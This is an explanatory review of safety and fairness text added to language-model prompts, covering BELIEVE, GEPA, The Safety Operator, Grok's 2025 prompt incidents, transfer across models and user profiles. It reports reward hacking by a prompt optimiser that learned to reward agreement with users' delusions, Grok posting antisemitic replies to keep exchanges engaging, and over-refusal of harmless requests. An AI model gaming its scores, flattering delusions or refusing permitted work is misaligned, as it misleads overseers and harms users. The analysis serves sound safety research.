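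The loop uses only two or four test prompts per group, or four or eight in total for men and women. With one reply per prompt, a single reply can change the score by 12 to 25 points. The loop also doesn't give the generator the replies, so the generator can't identify why an instruction scored badly.

### What BELIEVE did to OPT-IML

The main test used BOLD, a set of about 24,000 sentence openings that mention people, groups and ideologies. Bauer and colleagues ran it on OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the model's replies when the prompt had no added text, their best handwritten instruction, or the instruction their search had produced. They had no regard scores for political ideology because the regard classifier wasn't trained on it.

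| Subject | Added text | Negative sentiment (%) | Neutral sentiment (%) | Negative regard (%) | Neutral regard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | none | 11.7 | 25.2 | 11.7 | 28.7 |
| Gender | hand-written | 12.9 | 25.9 | 19.8 | 37.1 |
| Gender | generated | 9.2 | 33.6 | 6.5 | 33.2 |
| Race | none | 13.8 | 28.2 | 13.7 | 35.0 |
| Race | hand-written | 22.3 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 39.0 |
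| Race | generated | 24.0 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Political ideology | none | 18.3 | 31.7 | – | – |
| Political ideology | hand-written | 17.2 | 33.7 | – | – |
| Political ideology | generated | 13.9 | 28.7 | – | – |

The generated text worked on gender, while the hand-written text made both negative scores worse. On race, both texts made results worse, the generated one more so. On political ideology, the generated text reduced negative sentiment by 4.4 points. The generated text also failed on religion. The generator produced no meaningful instructions for instruction-tuned models, and the meaningful ones it produced for a base model did not reduce bias.

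The search's score ignores negative replies, and the race results show why this is a problem. The generated text raised the share of neutral replies from 28.2% to 35%, which the score counts as an improvement. But the share of negative replies rose even more, and both increases came at the expense of positive replies. On political ideology, negative sentiment fell, but so did the share of neutral replies, which the score counts as a decline. Bauer and colleagues suggest including negative replies in the score.

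Even a score that counted negative replies would be a weak measure of bias, because it pools replies about all groups and can improve while the gap between two groups grows. It also rewards leaving things out. When a version of the search used another generator, the winning text for race was "noting only positive attributes". A biography written under that instruction might omit an insult, but also the fact that the person had been imprisoned for their politics.

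Some winning texts had little to do with fairness. The one for gender begins "You may type a gender-inclusive name if you wish" and then says that a suitable word will be substituted. It reads like the help text on a web form, yet it gave the best gender results in the table. The score doesn't depend on what the text means, so any wording that happens to push the model towards flatter prose can win, and with so few test prompts, a text can win partly by luck. Bauer and colleagues don't know why the meaningless instructions worked. They recommend that a person check the results, although the gender text passed their check.

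The winning text for race, "Only respond with appropriate and harmless responses toward race", is one of the four seeds with the slot filled in. The "generated" result for race is therefore a second result for text that people wrote.

### The test on lists of famous people

Bauer and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for lists of ten famous people in each of 30 professions, with and without the instruction "Only generate responses that promote equality and diversity." Three annotators from the company judged which list was more inclusive, once for race and once for gender.

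For race, the annotators preferred the list with the instruction in 25 of 30 cases and called the other five ties. For gender, they preferred it in 14 cases, preferred the plain list in two and called 14 ties. They agreed well with each other on race and perfectly on gender.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT followed the instruction. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the instruction asked for diversity and the annotators scored diversity, not whether the lists still answered the question. In a shorter example, ChatGPT originally listed Kasparov, Fischer, Karpov, Carlsen and Lasker as five famous chess players. With the instruction, it replaced Fischer, Karpov and Lasker with Judit Polgár, Hou Yifan and Viswanathan Anand. Whether that is a better answer depends on what the user wanted the list for. The test also provides little evidence about the search, because the instruction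 is a shortened form of the team's hand-written text.

ChatGPT sometimes announced that its reply was meant to promote inclusion, and making the instruction less specific helped. In another example, when the team asked who the best soccer player was and added a line about gender equality, ChatGPT replied that there was no single best player, "as talent is not defined by gender", although the user hadn't asked about gender.

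### Newer ways of optimising the text

Policy text can have unwanted effects on answers to ordinary questions, which partly motivated later work. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a published preamble meant to counter job stereotypes: "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." When this preamble came before the question "What is a credit card?", the model interrupted its definition to talk about Austin.

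Xu and colleagues also criticise BELIEVE's instructions as specific to one dataset. Their own system first searches for strings of tokens that make a less biased reply more likely. The strings are nonsense, so ChatGPT rewrites them as readable instructions. A small model trained on about 18,000 of these rewrites then produces an instruction for each new request. Half of the training examples come from ordinary tasks, which teaches the model to leave gender out when it is irrelevant. On BBQ's gender questions, the system at least halved the bias scores of four open models. Xu and colleagues did not extend it to race or religion in these tests.

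*GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimiser that gives the model writing the prompt much more information than BELIEVE does. A strong model reads the current prompt along with a batch of requests, replies and scores, then rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new version scores better on the same batch, the program tests it on separate requests and adds it to a pool. The program then chooses the next prompt to improve from those in the pool that do best on at least one request, which keeps the search from settling too early on a single approach.

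An optimiser that writes better prompts can also exploit a flawed score more effectively. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the prompt optimiser GEPA with deliberately flawed scores. In one experiment, the model earned points for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. Prompts that exploited the flaw often described the strategy in plain words. When another model deleted those passages, the exploitation decreased and the replies improved by the intended standard. An operator could check optimised safety prompts in the same way, but this would probably be harder in practice, because most of these experiments explicitly asked the optimiser to look for exploits and the researchers told the deleting model which exploit to remove.

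*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) compared optimisers on 12 models. Half of the safety score came from refusing requests that were unsafe for a particular user, and half from helping with matched harmless requests. GEPA scored 0.669, and TextGrad, which improves prompts through written criticism, scored 0.747. The paper's own system, which also rewrites the program around the model, scored 0.781. Without its file of safety guidance, it scored 0.716, so its lead over TextGrad depended on that file.

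The system from *MAC* adds, edits and removes individual rules, which keeps the policy easy to read. It beat GEPA and another optimiser in eight of nine comparisons, but the task was finding private details in documents, and each subject had 16 test documents.

In *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a guard model writes new text for every request that a classifier flags. The text summarises the task, lists its risky elements and specifies what to refuse and what to answer. Another model scores the reply from 1 to 10, and if the score is low, the guard tries again. Against an automated attack on HarmBench requests, this reduced the harmful-answer rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 29.4% to 8.4%. The summary is meant to replace the user's own words, so a poor summary could spoil the answer to a harmless request that the classifier flagged by mistake. *Sysformer* (2025), which adapts the system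 prompt inside the network, raises the further risk that the user's words can influence a tailored system prompt.

The best-measured of these methods is the one in *The Safety Operator*, from Google. Dherin and colleagues report both harmful answers and over-refusal on requests kept out of the search, with confidence intervals. Their method looks for wording that has a strong effect on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones. It measures the effect with

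$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{safe}} \cdot A_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the list of numbers that the network holds at the end of the request when there is no safety instruction, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ is the same list when there is one. If the instruction changes nothing, $\lambda$ is 1. The search then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\lambda^2\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^2)^2\big]$$

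where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests. The first term rewards a large effect on harmful requests, and the second penalises any effect on harmless ones. The weight $\rho$ sets the balance. With $\rho$ at 5 or below, the search could push harmful answers under 2%, but over-refusal then exceeded 50%.

Dherin and colleagues started from a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tested Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

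| Safety instruction | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Original sentence | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| Sentence replaced by optimised numbers | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Sentence plus optimised nonsense | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Sentence plus optimised readable text | 10.9 | 18.8 |

The original sentence halved harmful answers but increased needless refusals. Optimisation then reduced both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) recommends judging prompts by discriminability, meaning how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, as well as by how readily the model refuses. Calculated from the rates in the table, discriminability is about 1.8 with no instruction, 1.9 with the original sentence and 2.3 with the optimised numbers. The original sentence mostly made the model more likely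 to refuse, while the optimised version also made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The gains are small, though, at about four requests in a hundred. Each optimised row is the strongest of several candidates, so its result is probably overstated. The confidence intervals come from five repeated replies to the same requests, so they don't show how much the result would change with different requests. For the readable text, the interval for over-refusal runs from 9.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher, so the text may not have reduced over-refusal at all. The optimised numbers can't be written as words, so a company that can only send text to a closed model can't use them. In a repeat on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, no version improved results on all the outside test sets.

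### Grok's system prompt in 2025

A mistake in a fixed system prompt can reach every user as soon as the operator saves the change. This happened three times in 2025 with xAI's chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X.

In February, an xAI employee added to Grok's prompt an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok briefly stopped using such sources. Users found the line in the publicly visible prompt, and xAI removed it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved.

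In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

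On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI ran experiments on the prompt and blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

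Grok 4, released the same week, had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. By 15 July xAI had added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok to distrust outside sources about its identity.

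The prompt may not fully explain Grok's behavior in July. The programmer Ian Bicking, also quoted by Willison, argues that a small change to a system prompt doesn't make other companies' models produce racist responses. If he is right, Grok's training had left it with unusually little resistance to bad instructions.

### Publishing the prompt as a check

The February case is the best argument for publishing prompts. Outsiders spotted a bad instruction that xAI's own procedures had missed, and the company removed it at once. Babuschkin said he was glad the prompts were open.

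Publication worked much less well in July, because the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history that xAI had published. Relying on this incomplete record, Willison suspected a different line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI did not blame that line. Willison criticised the company for updating the public copy by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

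Developers have good reasons to keep some text private. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a classifier-triggered reminder can forge it more convincingly, and one who knows where a rule stops can write requests that fall just outside it. Filled templates can also contain personal data. Grok's system prompt used to begin with the user's name, handle and location, so publishing it in full would have exposed the user. But secrecy also hides instructions like the one added in February, which served the company's owner rather than its users.

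These reasons don't apply to everything an operator might publish. The operator could release its policies and templates with the slots empty, along with the date of each change, and withhold detector thresholds and the wording of a few security reminders. Outside auditors could inspect the withheld material.

Reviewers who read the policy text will catch an instruction to ignore sources critical of the owner, but they are less likely to catch one that looks harmless and works badly. Few would object to a line asking a chatbot to keep its replies engaging, or to BELIEVE's request for "appropriate and harmless responses". To find these faults, an operator has to compare the model's replies with and without the new text before releasing it. Starting with a small share of users limits the harm from any faults the operator misses.

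## Fitting the template to the type of model

A policy text that works well on one model may have no effect on another, or make its responses worse. The "polite, respectful, and unbiased" prefix of 2022 lowered the toxicity of InstructGPT but not of GPT-3, its base model. The effect also varies among instruction-tuned models. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark places in images for harmful purposes, such as the part of a room where someone could inject drugs unnoticed by staff. A system prompt telling the models to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.1% to 88.8%, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 9.7% to 31%. With the same prompt, VisionReasoner-7B's refusal rate fell from 3.9% to 2.7%.

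Much of the difference probably comes from training. A base model may continue an instruction instead of following it, and VisionReasoner was trained to answer with coordinates. In a test of social bias, the reasoning VisionReasoner wrote before answering supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but the model still marked a target more than 99% of the time. Further training on examples of refusals raised its refusal rate on the first set of requests to 97.4%. An operator would gain little from rewording the policy text for a model like this.

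### How Amazon's system identifies the model

*Generative Language Models* notes that a prompt's structure and word choice can affect how well it steers a model. Amazon's system can therefore pick a template with phrasing or keywords that suit the type of model. It identifies the type from the model's name or number, or infers it from the user's device or from software such as the operating system or browser. The granted patent claims this step as an optional addition to the basic method. *Generative Language Models* doesn't list any types or show one policy phrased for two models.

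A model's name or number is a more reliable way to identify it than the user's device, since an operator normally knows which model it is calling. Inferring the model from the device could work if each generation of smart speaker used its own model. But the user's browser is almost no help in identifying a model on a remote server, and the operator can replace that model without the user's device changing. A system that relied on the device would then keep choosing templates for the old model.

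### One request in two forms

Bauer and colleagues give a concrete example of matching the form to the model. For base models, they put a short phrase in parentheses after the request. For instruction-tuned models, they put a full instruction before it. One of their test prompts is "The doctor's gender is", which the model has to continue. With the team's hand-written texts for gender, the two forms look like this:

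| Type of model | Augmented prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Base | The doctor's gender is (an objective view) |
| Instruction-tuned | Only generate responses that promote equality and diversity toward gender. The doctor's gender is |

For FLAN-T5, a small instruction-tuned model, they replaced the full stop after the instruction with a colon, following its developers' advice.

The parenthesis looks like a note in an ordinary document, the kind of text a base model has learned to continue. The full instruction looks more like the examples used in instruction tuning. This is a sensible reason for having two forms, but Bauer and colleagues don't report testing both on the same model, so it isn't clear how much the choice matters.

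### From small models to AlexaTM

The team tested whether text tuned on small models works on a much larger one. They used their search loop to produce one set of texts with GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, and another with FLAN-T5, which has 248 million. They then added these texts to prompts for AlexaTM, a base model from Amazon with 20 billion parameters.

| Subject | Added text | Negative sentiment (%) | Negative regard (%) |
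| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | none | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Gender | hand-written | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| Gender | tuned on GPT-Neo | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Gender | tuned on FLAN-T5 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Race | none | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Race | hand-written | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Race | tuned on GPT-Neo | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Race | tuned on FLAN-T5 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Political ideology | none | 11.6 | – |
| Political ideology | hand-written | 12.5 | – |
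| Political ideology | tuned on GPT-Neo | 8.7 | – |
| Political ideology | tuned on FLAN-T5 | 13.1 | – |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that their texts transfer effectively. The race results for the GPT-Neo text support this, since negative sentiment and negative regard both fell by more than chance would explain across 3,438 test prompts. On gender, negative sentiment fell from 12.4% to 10.2%, but negative regard rose from 4.0% to 5.5%. With 1,484 test prompts, both changes fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team saw no improvement on religion.

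Even the success on race is odd, because the winning text asks for additional information that would be helpful to users and doesn't mention race. The search was meant to increase neutral replies, but with this text their share fell from 37% to 22%, while the share with positive sentiment rose from 49.8% to 70.7%. The text seems to have made AlexaTM's writing more upbeat in general.

The FLAN-T5 texts did worse than the GPT-Neo texts on every measure in the table. GPT-Neo is a base model like AlexaTM, so this is some evidence for tuning text on the same type of model. But GPT-Neo is about 11 times the size of FLAN-T5, and the team tested only one text per subject from each.

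### Chat formats and missing system turns

Chat models also differ in the markers that separate turns, which each family of models learns in training. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four families of formats: Harmony, ChatML, INST and Claude-XML. A company that uses a model through a provider usually labels each message as system or user, and the provider's software adds the markers. A company that runs an open model has to apply the right format itself. If it uses another family's markers, the model may treat the policy text as part of the user's message.

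Some models have no system turn. Shayegani and colleagues left Molmo2, an open model that accepts both images and text, out of their system-prompt test for that reason. With such a model, the operator has to put the policy text in the user's turn, next to the request. Amazon's templates and both of BELIEVE's forms can already go there, so they need little change.

However, as with Amazon's unlabelled templates, nothing then separates the operator's rule from the user's words. In a long conversation, a rule in the first message also ends up far from the latest request unless the system repeats it. An operator that needs a firmer separation can choose another model or filter requests and replies.

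### What changed between two Claude prompts

Anthropic's published system prompts show how one developer adjusts its text from model to model. Anthropic says its updates to these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, the interface through which other companies use Claude. Those companies have to write their own policy text.

Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1. The newer prompt adds a paragraph on illegal drugs, which tells the model to refuse guidance on making, distributing or dosing them, but to provide information that could save a life, such as the signs of an overdose. Another addition forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, or to draw well-known characters.

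Anthropic also replaced its instructions on abusive users. The old version told the model to stay polite and allowed it to end the conversation after one warning. The new version tells it not to apologise excessively or become submissive. The rule on ending conversations seems to have moved to an unpublished part of the prompt. Anthropic dropped some rules against encouraging emotional dependence, including one against thanking users for reaching out. Neither Willison nor the AI-written summary in his article mentions any changes to the fairness lines, but the summary covers only the most interesting changes.

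The new passage on abusive users and the new line on keeping replies focused and concise are almost the same as ones in the April prompt for Opus 4.7. Anthropic left both out of the prompt for Fable 5 and then used them for Fable 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic chooses lines separately for each model, although other explanations are possible.

Some changes have nothing to do with the model. The rule about lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. But a ban on words such as "genuinely" and "honestly" corrects a habit in Claude's writing. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (dbreunig, 2026) draws on the same comparison to describe both model quirks and product design as moving targets. An operator could make upgrades easier by storing rules based on law or company policy, which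 apply to every model, separately from corrections for one model's habits, which may be useless or harmful for the next.

### Developers' advice for newer models

Anthropic advises writing shorter prompts for its newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company made this cut to its coding tool's prompt for the Fable 5 models. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said examples tend to constrain these models and that the company now tries to steer them through context instead of hard prohibitions. Anthropic also released a prompting guide for Fable 5. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026), an outside adaptation of it, covers what to delete from older prompts and what to add, and includes blocks of Anthropic's text to copy unchanged.

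This advice may not apply to safety rules. The prompt for Fable 5.1 gained several firm prohibitions and at least one detailed example, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. An operator moving to a stronger model could try shortening the general guidance first, and remove a safety rule only if tests show that replies stay as safe without it.

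### How well prompts transfer

Most research on prompt transfer uses ordinary tasks with clear right answers. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of performance on a new model "Model Drifting" and describes it as common and severe. Other studies' findings are more mixed.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles on seven of eight models and tested each prompt unchanged on the other seven. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the other seven worse. A prompt tuned on Jev, the second-weakest model, improved all the others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, whereas the best method for tuning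 prompts on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%. A template's success on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on others.

The results in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) are less encouraging. Borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in judging whether one statement follows from another, and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), most prompts shortened for one model still worked on others, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five other models.

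Studies of model size also seem to conflict. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues that ranked different orders of the same worked examples. The rankings for models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters correlated at only 0.05. But Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *S2LPP*, found that small and large models tend to prefer the same prompt templates for answering questions. Perhaps the order of examples carries little meaning, so its effect depends on the quirks of each model, while a clearly worded template helps most models.

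Venkataraman and colleagues found a similar split between a prompt's meaning and its form. Their task was to extract details such as size and colour from product listings. When the model changes, their system keeps the task rules fixed and searches for a better output structure, chat format and description of the model's role. It rejects any version whose output breaks the required format or the operator's policies. The rewritten text prompts performed only slightly better than a standard prompt. On a combined measure of missed and wrong details, the score rose from 75.1% to 76.5% for Amazon's Nova Lite and from 77.5% to 77.9% for the larger Nova Premier.

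Safety text may transfer less well between models. In *AEGIS* (2025), a prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini to detect malicious instructions caught 84% of attacks on that model, 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano.

### When the provider replaces the model

Even two versions of the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that grade search results. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version got right. A policy template could likewise improve average results after an upgrade while making replies about one group worse.

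Upgrades can also break the software around the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that their providers had withdrawn. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones accepted, so changing the model's name in the code wasn't enough. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application hid the failure, including one that identified dog breeds and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a failing risk classifier similarly labelled every request harmless, a system with conditional templates would stop inserting them, possibly without anyone noticing.

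*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure from the software company Tursio. Its engineers run a set of tests on the new version, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tests pass. They then check the existing workload for new errors. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

### What a model record would have to hold

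A system that selects templates by model needs a record of each model. Venkataraman and colleagues provide a partial precedent, with entries that include context length, sensitivity to the system prompt and default settings. They designed it for extracting product data, so the record below, for safety templates, is an inference from the evidence in this section.

| Entry | Why the system needs it |
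| --- | --- |
| Exact version | An upgrade can change the replies even if the model's name stays the same |
| Base or instruction-tuned | This determines whether to use a parenthesis or a full instruction |
| Chat format and system turn | These determine where the policy text can go |
| Accepted settings and retirement date | The operator can test a replacement before the old model disappears |
| Corrections for the model's habits | The operator can review them separately from lasting rules |
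| Test results for each template | These show whether the text works on this version |

The test results matter most, because the other entries mainly help the system deliver the text correctly. They should cover harmful answers, over-refusal and bias for each protected class, with and without the template. If a model has no results yet, the system shouldn't automatically reuse a template from a closely related model, because the two Gemini 2.5 models responded differently to the same protective prompt. A cautious operator would test the template first, or rely on filters until it had done so.

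## Adding the user's profile

The same reply can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. If someone asks how long a person can go without eating, an answer of one to two months may satisfy an ordinary reader's curiosity but harm a reader with anorexia. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that models should take the user's circumstances into account. An operator can do this by adapting the policy text to a user profile, meaning stored or inferred facts about the person asking.

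### Choosing a template or filling its slots

Amazon's system can use a profile to choose a template or to fill the template's slots with facts about the user. In the only example in *Generative Language Models*, the system uses the person's location to choose a template that tells the model to explain how some aspect of culture differs in other parts of the world. Claim 11 of the application covers filling slots from the profile.

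The main difference is whether the model receives personal facts about the user. These facts can stay in the operator's software if the profile only determines the choice of template, but any fact used to fill a slot becomes part of the prompt.

Suppose a user whom the system knows to be 15 asks, "How can I lose 10 kilos before summer?" The policy text might look like this (the wording is invented for illustration):

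| How the system uses the age | Policy text that the model reads |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | None, because the question looks harmless |
| To choose a template | "Do not give calorie limits, fasting plans or target weights. Encourage regular meals, and suggest seeing a doctor before trying to lose weight." |
| To fill a slot | "The user is 15 years old. Only give advice about food and weight that is safe for someone of this age." |

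Whoever wrote the chosen template has already decided what is safe for a teenager, so the model only has to follow the instructions. But it can't explain that the user is still growing, because it doesn't have that information. With the filled template, the model can use what it has learned about 15-year-olds, but it has to work out for itself which advice is unsafe. The age may also affect parts of the conversation that have nothing to do with weight.

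The chosen template can still indicate the user's age. If the version for minors suggests talking to "a parent or another trusted adult", the model can infer that the user is young. An operator that wants to keep the age out of the prompt has to avoid such phrases too.

In both cases, the system first has to detect that the question is risky for this user. A classifier that receives only the words about losing weight may output "none", and the system would then have no reason to add a template. The inventors address this by letting the classifier use the user's profile and demographics as context. The user's age can therefore influence both whether the system adds text and what text it adds.

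### How much the user's circumstances matter

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a reply depends on who receives it. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, with no information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for one with a specific profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which ranged from low to high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

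The replies scored about 5 for a generic user. When o3 had the user's profile, the same replies scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability but only 3 for highly vulnerable people. For people in between, health advice dropped to about 4, while financial advice scored about the same. The models' prompts had not changed, so these differences show how much risk an ordinary safety test can miss.

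In a second experiment, the team added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question, in sentences such as "I make about $35,000 a year". The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, closing roughly half of the two-point gap between them and the generic ratings.

The team tried adding the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant to safe advice, and separately the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. They had expected the choice to matter, but the results did not differ significantly, probably because the two lists were so similar. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

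The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The experiment also didn't directly test policy templates, because the facts appeared as the user's own words, without instructions for the model on how to use them. A template could add such instructions or include more of the 14 facts in each profile.

### Two benchmarks with different results

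A fuller profile produced a larger gain on PENGUIN, a benchmark that Wu, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*. The benchmark has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario has two versions, one with only the user's question and one that adds ten facts about the user, such as age, profession, emotional state and any history of self-harm. In one scenario, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love.

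Across six models, the average score rose from 2.8 out of 5 without facts about the user to 4.0 with them. The scores cover sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the reply fits the user's circumstances. A model without facts about the user can hardly fit its reply to their circumstances, so part of the gain follows from how the benchmark defines safety.

Some facts helped more than others, so the team built an agent that decides which facts to ask the user for and when it has enough information to answer. It improved scores by up to 31.6% and asked 2.7 questions on average. This suggests that an operator can get much of the benefit without storing a full profile.

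The results on U-SafeBench, the benchmark from In and colleagues, are much less encouraging. It has 157 profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that are risky only for a user with the given profile. In one, a pregnant user asks a shopping agent to buy beer. Another 429 requests are harmless. The team made these by replacing the original profile with a general one, such as a healthy adult man with no criminal record. The model always receives the profile and should refuse the risky requests and carry out the harmless ones.

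The 18 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, refused an average of 18.6% of the risky requests and 18.4% of the harmless ones. This suggests that most models barely used the profile when deciding whether to refuse, though the comparison is rough because the two sets may contain a different mix of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the risky requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones. Models refused only 9.9% of risky requests when acting as agents for the user, compared with 43.1% when answering questions.

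The team then split the task into two steps. Each model first read the profile and wrote guidelines on what it should not tell this user or do for them, which served as its policy text. It then answered the request with those guidelines in the prompt.

| Model | Risky requests refused: profile only (%) | Risky requests refused: with guidelines (%) | Harmless requests carried out: profile only (%) | Harmless requests carried out: with guidelines (%) |
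| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8 | 83.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.2 | 39.7 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4 | 40.0 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4 | 28.7 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| Average of 15 chat models | 21.3 | 28.0 | 79.8 | 77.9 |

Most of the larger models in the table improved considerably, while Mistral 7B hardly changed. This is some evidence that a bare fact in a slot helps less than a fact with a rule. Operators could also help models that can't work out the rule by writing it in advance, though the team did not test human-written guidelines.

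The two benchmarks probably disagree because they reward different behaviour. A model can raise its PENGUIN score without refusing, by using the profile to write a more careful and sympathetic reply. U-SafeBench counts only refusals as safe, so a reply that answers the question with a suitable warning would normally count as a failure.

The refusals that U-SafeBench counts as correct are also debatable. By its standard, a model should refuse to order margarita ingredients for a user with depression, or to tell someone with a conviction for arson how to start a fire quickly. Many people would find these refusals patronising or unfair. They also conflict with policies on equal treatment. Amazon's list of protected classes includes pregnancy, serious disease and disability, so an operator could tell a model to treat pregnant users equally but to refuse them things that it buys for everyone else.

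Users' preferences are separate from safety. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries chatted with several versions of Llama without knowing which was which. In one version, the system prompt described the user. For some participants it gave only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, and for others it also included a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o. Adding the summary made very little difference. Participants preferred versions trained further on people's ratings, including one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, which used no personal facts.

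### Rules for users under 18

At least one major product already applies different rules depending on the user's age. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of its chatbot for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if its system estimates that they are under 18, or if they give their age as 13 to 17. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that this version's rules exclude romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

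This is closer to choosing a template than to filling one in, because an estimate of the user's age selects a whole set of rules. It may not be prompt augmentation, though, since OpenAI could apply the rules through a system prompt, training, filters or some combination. The company says the product builds on its under-18 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave with teenagers. That suggests the model itself is meant to follow the rules, but it could either read them in its prompt or have learned them in training.

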